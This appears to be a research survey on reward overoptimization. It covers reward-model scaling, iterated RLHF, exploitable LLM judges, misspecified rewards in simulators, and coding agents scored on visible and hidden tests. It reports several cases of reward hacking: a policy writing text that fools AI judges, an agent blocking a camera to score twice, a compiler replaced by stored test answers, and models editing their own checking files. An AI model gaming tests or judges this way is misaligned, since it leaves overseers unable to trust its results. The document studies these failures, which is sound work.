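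Khalaf and colleagues' claim that true quality changes direction at most once as best-of-n draws more answers does not hold for every bounded true reward. Suppose that an answer is good if its proxy score lies between the 50th and the 90th percentile or in the top 0.1%, and worthless otherwise. The chance that best-of-n returns a good answer is 40% with one draw, 61% with three, 7% with 30 and 63% with 1,000. The claim does hold if average quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. When that condition fails, a search for the best n that assumes one peak may stop at the wrong peak.

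### A gold model is not a person

The main objection to the founding experiment is that it measures "true" quality with another reward model, the gold model. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that any inference from the experiment to deployed systems has the same weakness. In the riddle, for example, the gold model scored the pothole answer above the correct one, "A sponge", so the apparent recovery at 30,000 draws was a change from the right answer to a wrong one.

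Gold models also agree only moderately with human choices. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that its gold model matched 75.2% of held-out human preferences, and Raychev and colleagues' story judge matched 79% of the rankings from Reddit votes. Part of the shortfall is noise in people's choices. But both figures come from the original datasets, and agreement may be lower on the unusual text that optimization produces. For example, in one run by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the stories at the rating peak had the same opening line.

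Gao and colleagues distinguish the mismatch between the proxy and its training labels from the mismatch between those labels and what people intend. Their experiment measures only the first, and they call the omission of the second its main limitation. They report visually similar curves in another question-answering setting, WebGPT, but say the synthetic setup itself still needs to be checked because reward models may make correlated errors.

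The objection is weaker for the narrower question of whether a learned imitation drifts away from its target under optimization. The gold model is a definite target, the proxies learned from its labels, and the two scores diverged as optimization increased. Rafailov and colleagues also found that quality rose and then fell when the comparisons came from people and the judge was GPT-4, so the pattern doesn't depend on a gold model labelling the training data for its own proxies.

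The objection applies more strongly to the numbers. If the gold model shares errors with its proxies, true quality would start to fall earlier than the measurements show. The gold model may also make errors of its own on unfamiliar text, in which case some of the measured decline could come from those errors rather than a loss of quality.

Human judges would remove the second problem but not all of the first, because people have blind spots too, as the hurried judges in Wen and colleagues' experiments did. Rafailov and colleagues cite user studies of overoptimization alongside the controlled experiments.

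## Reward models: whether better proxies keep pace with stronger optimization

Most of the experiments so far kept the reward model fixed while increasing optimization. But developers can also improve the reward model by making it larger, training it on more comparisons, letting it reason before it scores, or collecting new comparisons once the language model has changed. If such improvements move the turning point outwards as fast as optimization grows, true quality never has to fall.

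### Larger reward models and more comparisons

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the constants *a* and *b* in the formulas for the gold score changed roughly logarithmically with the reward model's size. Under reinforcement learning, size hardly affected *a*, so nearly all the benefit came from a smaller *b*, which means the improvement diminishes more slowly.

The gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where d is the square root of KL, so a modest cut in b can move the peak much further out. If a/b is 2, the peak is at 7.4 nats. Cutting b by a fifth raises the ratio to 2.5 and moves the peak to 20 nats. But if b falls logarithmically with reward model size, each further cut of the same size requires multiplying the model's size by the same factor again. The trend also can't continue indefinitely, because b would eventually fall below zero. And every proxy was smaller than the gold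 model, so the trend provides no evidence about reward models larger than the source of their labels.

Reward models of every size did little better than chance at predicting preferences when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that number, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass through 8,000 raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger models did not need far fewer comparisons to pass this threshold. This finding contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so the 2,000 threshold may be specific to their set-up.

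### How much optimization a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues derived one from a simplified model. Each possible answer has a gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the expected gain in gold reward cannot exceed

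σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit, and the proof treats them separately.

When scores are normally distributed, a KL divergence of K nats from the original distribution can raise their average by at most √(2K) standard deviations, because raising it by t standard deviations requires a divergence of at least t²/2 nats.

For the data half of the argument, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and because rewards are independent, the data give no information about any other answer. Even perfect use of the data therefore can't do better than picking the best relevant answer among those 2M. About 2pM of them are relevant, and their rewards are normally distributed, so the best lies at most about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above the mean.

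Aouad and colleagues show that a dataset can come close to this limit. They use M comparisons to compare every pair in a fixed set of about √(2M) answers, which ranks the whole set. With 300,000 comparisons, the set contains 774 answers, far fewer than the 600,000 in the upper limit. But the gain depends on the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers, so for large datasets the two bounds differ by a factor of no more than about √2. If the labels are noisy, ranking answers by the share of comparisons they win gives nearly the same result once the set is large.

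### The price of keeping pace

Increasing KL beyond the data limit brings no further gain, so the useful KL is roughly log(pM) at best and log(p√(2M)) with the all-pairs design. Under the first expression, one more nat of useful KL requires e (about 2.7) times as many comparisons. Under the second, it requires e² (about 7.4) times as many, because the useful KL depends on the square root of M. Going from 6 nats to 10 therefore requires between e⁴ and e⁸ times as many comparisons.

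| Useful KL (nats) | Best-of-n draws that reach it | Comparisons needed, relative to 6 nats | Largest possible gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,100 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 8,100 | 7 to 55 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 55 to 3,000 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 1.3 billion | 1.2 million to 1.4 trillion | 6.3 |

Each additional nat also takes about 2.7 times as many draws, so the number of comparisons needed grows at least in proportion to the number of draws and at most with its square. Draws take only computing time, while comparisons may require human attention. Going from 6 nats to 10 also adds little, at most one standard deviation of quality.

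Two of the model's assumptions may make the required growth in comparisons look faster than it is in practice. First, Aouad and colleagues assume that the pairs are chosen in advance. If each comparison could depend on the results of earlier ones, ordinary sorting could rank the 774 answers with about 7,000 noiseless comparisons instead of 300,000, and the required growth would fall close to a factor of e per nat.

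The second assumption, that rewards are independent, matters more because it rules out learning from similar answers, which is the purpose of a reward model. In the experiments, the proxies produced gains even though none of the evaluation prompts appeared in the training data. Taken literally, the theory would predict no gain on answers that nobody had compared. The fraction p is meant to represent generalization to such answers, but nobody has measured p for a real reward model, and a better model might raise it.

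### What the experiments on data measured

Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each proxy, they drew up to 8,192 answers per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8 nats, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57% for a straight line in M.

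The data therefore show strongly diminishing returns, but they support the exact formula less clearly. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6, and over that range it is almost linear in log M. For the smallest proxy, log M itself explained 99.0% of the variation, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than the square root. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, the square root fitted significantly better. The results also held when Aouad and colleagues reweighted the sampled answers by their proxy scores, an idealized form of reinforcement learning, but they did not train any policies.

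They plot whole curves for four dataset sizes but fit and discuss only the peak of each, so the law does not determine whether gold reward falls or levels off past the limit. They also did not test how the KL at the peak grows with M, so the increase in M needed for each extra nat remains a theoretical result.

In the theory, gold reward levels off. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of each answer's reward given the data, so its average score always equals the average gold reward. An optimizer that raises one must raise the other, and both stop rising once it has used all the information in the data. Scarce data alone thus explains a plateau, but the falls that Gao and colleagues measured need a further cause, such as a reward model that gives confident scores to answers unlike any in its training data.

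### Collecting fresh labels

One way to avoid that misplaced confidence is to retrain the reward model regularly. Developers optimize for a while, collect comparisons of the language model's new answers, retrain the reward model on them, and then continue optimizing. Platforms similarly revise the metrics they use to rank content.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b·log d). If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, each round gains (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)). Adding them up gives

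R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k),

so splitting the same distance into k rounds adds b·d·log k to the final gold reward. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail once rounds become very short. Fresh labels also leave a unchanged, so they do nothing about the part of the gap that comes from ordinary selection on noise.

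The formula's predictions for many rounds are very optimistic. Its turning point moves out in proportion to k, and the peak gain grows in the same proportion, so ten rounds would bring ten times the best gain of one round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds. In each, they used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a 70-million-parameter proxy (160 million in some runs) on the labels, and optimized a 410-million-parameter language model against the proxy. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once KL passed about 200 nats, and fell below zero. By the fourth, it stayed positive at high KL under every way of combining the labels they tried, provided that the language model restarted from its original version each round.

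Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. But proxies trained only on the newest labels also did much better than those of the first round, with no more data, so the freshness of the labels mattered as well as their number. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every design.

Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the previous round's language model, which is what the formula's additive distances imply. These models overoptimized in the second round and did not recover. Their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round, even though their reward models had new labels. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the models' answers, which left later rounds little to select from. Averaging the weights of the old and new models helped on average, but the worst cases still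 did not recover. Correcting a proxy may therefore not undo what the language model has already learned from it. The models were small, and the labels came from a gold model rather than from people, so the experiment did not test how well people would spot the flaws in each round's new answers.

### Larger judges and judges that reason

Many developers now use a language model as a judge to score answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger judges, or judges that write out their reasoning first, stay more reliable when other models are trained to raise their scores. They trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate the scores of a 120-billion-parameter gold judge, then trained three language models for up to 1,200 steps to score well with the smaller judges.

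Among judges that scored without reasoning, larger ones led to a higher peak in gold score and a later fall, but none prevented the fall. By the end of training, every language model had severely exploited its judge, and a KL penalty did not prevent this.

With reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising to the end of training, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read the answers of one of these models and found that it was no longer doing the tasks. It had learned to write text that got undeservedly high scores from AI judges, including the gold judge. This also worked on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, where the 8-billion-parameter model beat a much stronger baseline about 90% of the time in creative writing. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn about such text did not help.

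An experimenter who looked only at the gold score would have concluded that reasoning had removed the turning point. The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, and judges of the same size that learned only from its scores did not produce the effect. The reasoning judges probably picked up the gold judge's blind spots by imitating its reasoning, which would explain the difference. In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments, where a judge trained on readers' votes measured quality, reasoning judges did not prevent quality from falling.

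The goal can be measured more reliably in school mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained language models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against judges that marked solutions correct or incorrect without seeing the right answer. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. Yet the judges accepted more and more answers wherever Wang recorded how many they accepted.

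Wang scored the damage on a scale from 0, where a judge accepts wrong answers no more often than at the start, to 1, where it accepts them all. Against the smaller language model, Qwen judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters scored 0.98, 0.82 and 0.37. Larger judges did better within each model family, but scores for judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families ranged from 0.37 to 0.85. Accuracy fell from 33% to 2% under the weakest judge and ended where it began under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge.

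In one comparison that Wang chose beforehand, the judge with the larger lead over the language model failed 3.5 times sooner. If "race" were the right picture and only the lead mattered, that judge should have lasted at least as long. The result suggests that a judge's own accuracy matters more than its lead, but twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and only one of the judges was smaller than the model it judged.

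In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model using a judge weaker than the model itself. The model quickly learned to exploit the judge, and it learned to exploit an even weaker judge faster. The exploitation stopped when a second model criticized each answer before the judge decided. An extra round of debate made up for the weaker judge, so changing the procedure can partly substitute for a stronger judge.

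Automatic checkers, which compare an answer with a known solution, may not avoid the problem. Kenton and colleagues found that the gap between rewards on training questions and rewards on new questions was larger with checkable rewards than with a judge, though this may come from the model memorizing questions as much as from it exploiting flaws. According to Wang's review of earlier work, Huang and colleagues found that more accurate language-model checkers for mathematics were still exploited during reinforcement learning, especially those given extra training as checkers.

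### Whether test scores predict resistance

Developers usually choose a reward model by how well it agrees with known preferences on a fixed set of answers. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal error on such a test would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this.

Liu and colleagues found clear exceptions. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 for agreement with the gold judge, and 89.7 when it also received written marking criteria, but language models trained against either version ended with low gold scores. Models trained against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge ended with high gold scores, although that judge scored only 85.9 for agreement. Another version of the smaller judge, trained without the gold judge's reasoning, scored 85.1 and led to low gold scores. Agreement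 with the gold judge therefore failed to predict the gold scores of the trained models, and those scores were themselves misleading.

Wang's results are more encouraging. The better a judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones before training, the less the training fooled it. The rank correlation across the 12 pairings was −0.69, with a wide uncertainty range of −0.94 to −0.14. Ranking three new judges by initial accuracy also gave the right order, but a random ranking would be right one time in six.

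The method of optimization may explain part of the disagreement. Wang cites work by Kim and colleagues in which scores on a test of mathematical reward models tracked results under best-of-n. Best-of-n chooses among answers the original model could already write, and a fixed test can include plenty of those. Long reinforcement learning can produce kinds of answer that no one thought to include in the test, as Liu and colleagues' model did after several hundred steps.

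## Reinforcement learning in simulators where the true reward is known

In a simulation, researchers can define the goal as a formula and calculate it exactly. A traffic simulator records when every car sets off and arrives, so researchers don't need a gold reward model or a judge to estimate journey times. If the goal falls while the proxy rises, the fall can't be an error in measuring the goal. But the researchers choose the formula, and other people may want something different.

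The optimizer in these experiments is a reinforcement learning agent. It observes the simulation, acts and receives a reward. Training adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, to collect as much reward as possible. The agent trains only on the proxy reward, and the researchers calculate the true reward separately.

### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine proxies by hand for four simulators. In the first, a few self-driving cars share a highway with simulated human drivers. In the second, a policymaker tightens or loosens social distancing during a COVID outbreak. In the third, an agent doses a diabetic patient with insulin. The fourth is the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some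 represented the same idea with a different quantity, and one measured only part of the road.

The main measure of optimization strength was the size of the agent's neural network, which varied by two to four orders of magnitude. As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them.

| Simulator | Proxies tested | Goal fell | Goal fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
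| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In one of the traffic cases, self-driving cars have to merge from a ramp onto a busy highway. The goal is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed. Agents with small networks merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stop their cars on the ramp and never merge. The highway cars no longer have to brake, and they greatly outnumber the cars on the ramp, so average speed goes up. But the passengers on the ramp are stuck, so the average commute gets longer.

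Average speed can rise even as the average journey gets longer, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 drive at 20 meters per second and cover a kilometer in 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 drive at 25 meters per second and take 40 seconds. While the car is stopped, the average speed is 23.8 meters per second instead of 20, but if it waits ten minutes before driving its own kilometer, the average journey takes about 69 seconds instead of 50.

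Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition. Merging and blocking the ramp are different strategies with little in between, which may be why performance on the goal dropped suddenly. Results from the small networks gave little warning of the drop. They also tried to detect the change by comparing each agent's actions with those of a trusted smaller agent, but every detector they tested did little better than chance, or worse, in at least one case.

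In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the goal was the ordinary game score. The proxy and the goal rose together as networks got larger, even though shooting enemies earns points. Agents with larger networks steered better, survived much longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. However, a bug could halt the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running, and some agents used it to collect survival reward without flying anywhere.

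### Other ways to strengthen the agent

Network size is an imperfect measure of strength, because a larger network does not always make a more capable agent. Pan and colleagues therefore checked three others:

- Training steps: in Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that underpenalized jerky movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it.
- Fineness of action: when the self-driving cars could control their acceleration more precisely, the proxy stayed about the same and the true reward fell.
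- Quality of observation: when the COVID policymaker had results from more random tests, the proxy again stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly.

The Riverraid result complicates the count of five in nine. The proxy appears to be the same in both comparisons, but it counts as harmless when network sizes are compared and has a turning point when optimization is measured in training steps. In the other two checks, the gap widened although the proxy had not increased. Finer control also expands the set of possible actions, so it is a different kind of change from more search by the same agent.

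### What counts as the true reward

In the insulin experiment, the gap between proxy and goal depends heavily on which goal is chosen. Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the expected cost of treatment as the goal, because a poorer patient may choose the cheapest plan. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which raised the total cost, and many people would call that result a success. Similarly, the larger COVID networks imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The true reward fell because it included the political damage from imposing rules before the public could see a reason for them.

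Laidlaw and colleagues roughly reversed the insulin case, making health the goal and cost the proxy, and the true reward fell there too. They also reused the traffic and COVID simulators and added a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy gives the robot extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. Unlike Pan and colleagues, they compared each result with a sensible starting policy, such as a model of human driving, so their figures show whether optimizing the proxy led to a net loss of true reward. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better). The third column shows results with a penalty for straying from the states and actions of the starting policy.

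| Simulator | Starting policy | Trained on proxy with penalty | Trained on proxy without penalty | Trained on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.15 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −11.17 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −47.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 9.17 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

All four proxies improved the goal under restrained optimization and caused a net loss under unrestrained optimization. The loss was about 41 times as large as the improvement from training on the goal itself in traffic, but only 1.3 times as large in the tomato world. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the true reward, which nobody could do outside a simulator. They also picked these simulators as known examples of reward hacking, so the results can't be used to estimate how common net losses are.

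### Random goals and random proxies

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used randomly generated proxies to estimate how often the true reward rises and then falls as a proxy is optimized. They generated small artificial worlds: grids, grids with a cliff edge, branching trees, and worlds with random rules for what follows each action. For each world they drew two random reward functions, used one as the goal, and blended the two to make ten proxies, ranging from close copies of the goal to nearly unrelated rewards.

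Instead of varying a neural network, they calculated the best policy under a requirement to act partly at random and relaxed that requirement in 27 steps. The agent's behavior ranged from almost random under the weakest optimization to close to the best possible policy for the proxy under the strongest. Calculating the policies directly kept accidents of training out of the comparison.

The goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, counting drops of any size. Most drops were small. In follow-up runs on random worlds, the average drop was roughly 1% to 3% of the distance between the worst and the best possible policy, apparently with cases without a drop counted as zero. Proxies further from the goal had larger drops and earlier turning points. The number of states in the world made no significant difference.

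### Why the goal turns a corner

Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall geometrically. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The points fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, and the corners are policies that never choose at random. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of its coordinates, so every reward function has one direction in which it rises fastest.

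In two dimensions the polytope is a polygon. For example, a delivery robot might spend half its time at road crossings and half at front doors. Let x be the share of crossings where it crosses without waiting, and y the share of doors where it rings the bell. Its possible policies fill a square, with x and y each between 0 and 1. The proxy measures delivery speed and equals x + 2y. The goal also counts safety and equals −x + 2y. The directions of these two rewards are 53° apart.

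| Stage | x | y | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, acting at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Top edge of the square | 0.75 | 1 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Top right corner | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

At first the optimizer moves in the proxy's direction, and the goal rises too because the two directions are less than 90° apart. At the top edge the robot rings every bell, so y can't increase. The optimizer can then raise the proxy only by moving along the edge, which means the robot crosses more roads without waiting, and the goal falls.

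The goal doesn't always fall after the path reaches an edge. If the goal were 2x + y, it would rise from 1.5 to 2.5 at the edge and then to 3 at the corner. In larger worlds the path hits one face after another, and each turn may send it in a direction that lowers the goal. Each turn also leaves a less direct route for raising the proxy, which makes a fall in the goal more likely as optimization continues.

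Unless the angle between proxy and goal is zero, the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Optimizing almost any imperfect proxy could therefore lower the true reward, but the optimizer may never take a path on which that happens. This is how most of the random proxies could be imperfect without producing a turning point.

The geometry also limits the damage in these small environments. No policy can earn less true reward than the worst corner, and the gap stops growing once the optimizer reaches the proxy's best corner. Giving the agent new actions changes the shape and therefore the limit. Along the optimizer's path, the true reward can switch abruptly from rising to falling, but its value does not jump. The sudden drops that Pan and colleagues report are differences between separately trained networks, which can learn quite different policies.

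### Stopping before the turn

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping optimization before the true reward falls. The rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between proxy and goal. The optimizer stops when the proxy's rate of gain per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times the highest possible rate.

The robot's proxy can gain at most √5, or 2.24, per unit of distance. With θ at 53°, sin θ is 0.8, so the threshold is 1.79. The proxy gains only 1 per unit along the top edge, so the robot stops when it reaches that edge, where the goal peaks. But the robot would also stop there if the goal were 2x + y, which is only 37° from the proxy, and would miss a third of the available improvement.

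In the experiments the rule prevented every fall, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of world. In the random worlds the typical loss was close to zero, and a minority of cases with large losses produced the average of 10%. In the cliff worlds the median loss was above 40%. About four fifths of all cases had no fall to prevent, so the rule often gave up reward for protection that wasn't needed. The guarantee also fails if θ is too small, meaning that the goal is further from the proxy than the designer assumed.

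### Planning further ahead

An agent can also optimize harder by taking more of the future into account. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a grid world where the agent moves blocks and can interfere with the camera that its reward depends on. The agent is supposed to score with one block, but an agent trained to maximize reward over the whole episode blocked the camera's view and then scored twice.

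A second agent optimized only the reward for its next action, which included an overseer's estimate of how useful that action would be later. It did not learn the trick, because blocking the camera increases reward only in later steps. The comparison changes both the horizon and the use of the overseer's estimate, and Farquhar and colleagues built the world so that cheating takes several steps. In the random worlds of Karwowski and colleagues, which were not designed this way, drops were also larger for agents that gave the future more weight, but the correlation was only 0.07.

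### Five in nine or one in five

Pan and colleagues found a fall in 56% of their cases and Karwowski and colleagues in 19%. These figures are compatible because they describe different collections of proxies. Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies to study misspecified rewards, four of them for one traffic simulator. Karwowski and colleagues made theirs by blending random numbers, so the 19% depends on the blend and would probably have been lower if all the proxies had been close copies of the goal. Neither figure is the chance that a reward written for a new task will fail.

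A random blend also differs from a proxy that an engineer would choose. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers imagine ordinary behaviour and choose a reward that tracks the goal for that behaviour. They therefore define a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the goal under a stated starting policy. This excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the goal with its sign reversed.

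This definition depends on the starting policy. Laidlaw and colleagues found that under human-like driving, higher average speed went with shorter commutes. Pan and colleagues instead compared whole runs of their trained agents, and average speed in the merging case was the only proxy that correlated negatively with the goal. Most of the others correlated strongly with it, including some that failed.

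A representative sample would need a defined population, such as every reward function that engineers in one field used in a given year. Researchers would need to record the proxies before anyone knew how training turned out, because collections of known failures leave out the rewards that worked. They would also have to start from the same behaviour as the engineers, optimize as hard as the engineers would, and report whether the true reward fell and by how much.

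Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sampled goals instead of proxies. For the traffic and COVID simulators, they kept each trained policy fixed and scored it on 1,000 possible goals at each level of correlation with the proxy. Each goal was a different weighting of known features, such as commute time and acceleration. The starting policy had the lowest average score at every level, so training on the proxy with safeguards against straying too far helped on average. They did not vary the strength of optimization, so the results cannot show a turning point. The sampled goals also leave out anything that nobody listed as a feature.

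## Coding agents scored on visible and hidden tests

Researchers can use a formula to score an agent in a simulator, but nobody has a formula for whether a large program does what its users need. Coding agents are language models that write, run and revise programs with little supervision. They can produce more code than a developer has time to read, so developers judge the result mostly by automated tests. The proxy is the share of these tests that the program passes. To measure the goal separately, researchers keep a second set of tests hidden from the agent, or inspect how the agent got its result.

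Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench, a benchmark of 30 programming tasks. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines of code for a text parser to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. For each task, the agent receives a written specification, unfinished starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, which it can run repeatedly. An average of 93 hidden tests then check whether features that work alone also work together. Every reference solution passes both sets, so a perfect score is possible.

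Zhao and colleagues work at Weco AI, which makes AIDE, one of the three search methods they compare. Their results don't consistently favour AIDE, which produced the best hidden scores with one agent but the largest gap between visible and hidden scores with another.

SpecBench's starter code is unfinished, so the hidden score has almost no room to end below its starting value. The benchmark can therefore show a large gap between visible and hidden scores, or a turning point, but it can hardly show a net loss.

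### Longer programs and longer searches

Nearly every agent scored close to 100% on the visible tests, whatever the task. The gap between visible and hidden scores grew with the length of the reference solution. In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues report that the 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by 28 percentage points with each tenfold increase in length. The body of the paper gives 27. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. However, length predicts the gap in any single run poorly, with an R² of 0.21.

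The trend with task length also shows that the same number of tests covers a large task less well than a small one, not what happens when an agent optimizes harder, because length doesn't measure optimization strength. Short tasks averaged 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, while long tasks averaged 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests, so the number of visible tests per thousand lines fell from about ten to about one. The possible interactions between features also multiply, since ten features form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950.

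Zhao and colleagues tested that by tracking the gap at each search step. The typical gap never closed. For two of the three agents, it started smaller and grew late in the search, and the gap at the 90th percentile often grew too. It stayed flatter under a method that always keeps the program with the best visible score so far.

In one run on the C compiler task, an early version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version contained no compiler, only stored answers to the visible tests, and passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. AIDE selects by visible score, so it kept the later version. This resembles the rare fault in the worked model, where a single large error outranks everything of real quality. Deliberate exploits like this were rare in SpecBench.

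In an earlier version of the work, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up small programs that run on graphics processors. The proxy was the speed of the program by itself, and the goal was the speed of training a whole AI model that used it. After ten search steps, the share of tasks where the proxy improved was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share where the goal improved. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points.

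This is better evidence about optimization strength, because the tasks and agents stayed the same while the search got longer. But the measure counts any task without a real speed-up as a failure. If a program accounts for 2% of training time, improving it can save at most 2%, which noise could hide. Some of the 57.8 points may come from legitimate improvements that were too small to matter.

Asking the agent to check its own work for gaming had mixed results. When the agent checked after each improvement in the proxy, the share of optimizations that raised only the proxy fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. But on ten algorithm-design problems, the same instruction increased that share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

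### Gaming or inability

Longer searches often widened the worst gaps, but more capable models had smaller ones. These findings are compatible because searching for longer and using a more capable model are different ways to increase optimization. Every model scores near 100% on the visible tests, so a model that passes more hidden tests has a smaller gap, regardless of how inclined it is to cheat.

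Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Countdown-Code* that ordinary mistakes can also make a program pass visible tests and fail hidden ones, so this pattern alone is not evidence of reward hacking. The programs that Zhao and colleagues inspected support this. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its commands worked individually but failed when a query combined them. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate, and failures of this kind were much more common than exploits, especially among weaker models.

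Another experiment helps separate gaming from inability. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the hidden set unchanged. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work but previously had no reason to. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. The researchers conclude that some of these combinations were hard to program, which does not fit well with their decision to count the whole gap as reward hacking.

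Gaps can also arise when tests omit a requirement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, working against a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all its failures came from accepting invalid programs, and the standard suite contained no invalid programs. The compiler handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined features, so neither cheating nor inability explains much of the gap.

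### Training runs with a separate check

Khalifa and colleagues built a task that lets researchers distinguish cheating from mistakes exactly, which they need to do to find out whether optimization produces cheating. The model must combine a few given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file checks the answer, but the model can edit both. It earns the proxy reward when the check passes. The true reward depends on whether the answer solves the original puzzle.

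They first trained eight small open models by reinforcement learning, with the same flawed proxy as the only reward. Two learned to cheat, so the proxy diverged from the goal, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

The researchers then took the models that had not cheated and trained them on 15,599 worked examples from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. In about 190 of these examples (1.2%), the stronger model had cheated unprompted. The models hardly cheated after this first stage, but several began to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, eventually cheated more than 96% of the time, and their true success rate collapsed as their proxy score rose. One Llama model with 8 billion parameters kept a cheating rate near zero throughout.

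A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes tries. The examples led the models to attempt cheating occasionally, and optimization then reinforced it. In a follow-up with small models and 2,000 examples, Khalifa and colleagues raised the share of cheating examples from 5% to 20%, and cheating generally started earlier.

They also compared countermeasures on the most susceptible model. All of them brought cheating below 20%, but they differed in what happened to the goal:

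- A strict instruction not to tamper with the tests drove true success to zero, and a milder one left it near 40%.
- A penalty for detected cheating let true success recover and keep rising.
- Removing the cheating examples before training kept cheating near zero, and true success reached about 78%, the best result of all.

Cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems. Among one model's solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, the share that cheated rose from 4% to 41%. An AI monitor judged which solutions cheated, so these figures are less certain than the puzzle results.

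Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, observed a longer decline in the goal score. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on competition programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses as the proxy. A complete set of tests measured the goal, though such tests are less exact than checking arithmetic. The proxy score rose to 0.86, while the goal score peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

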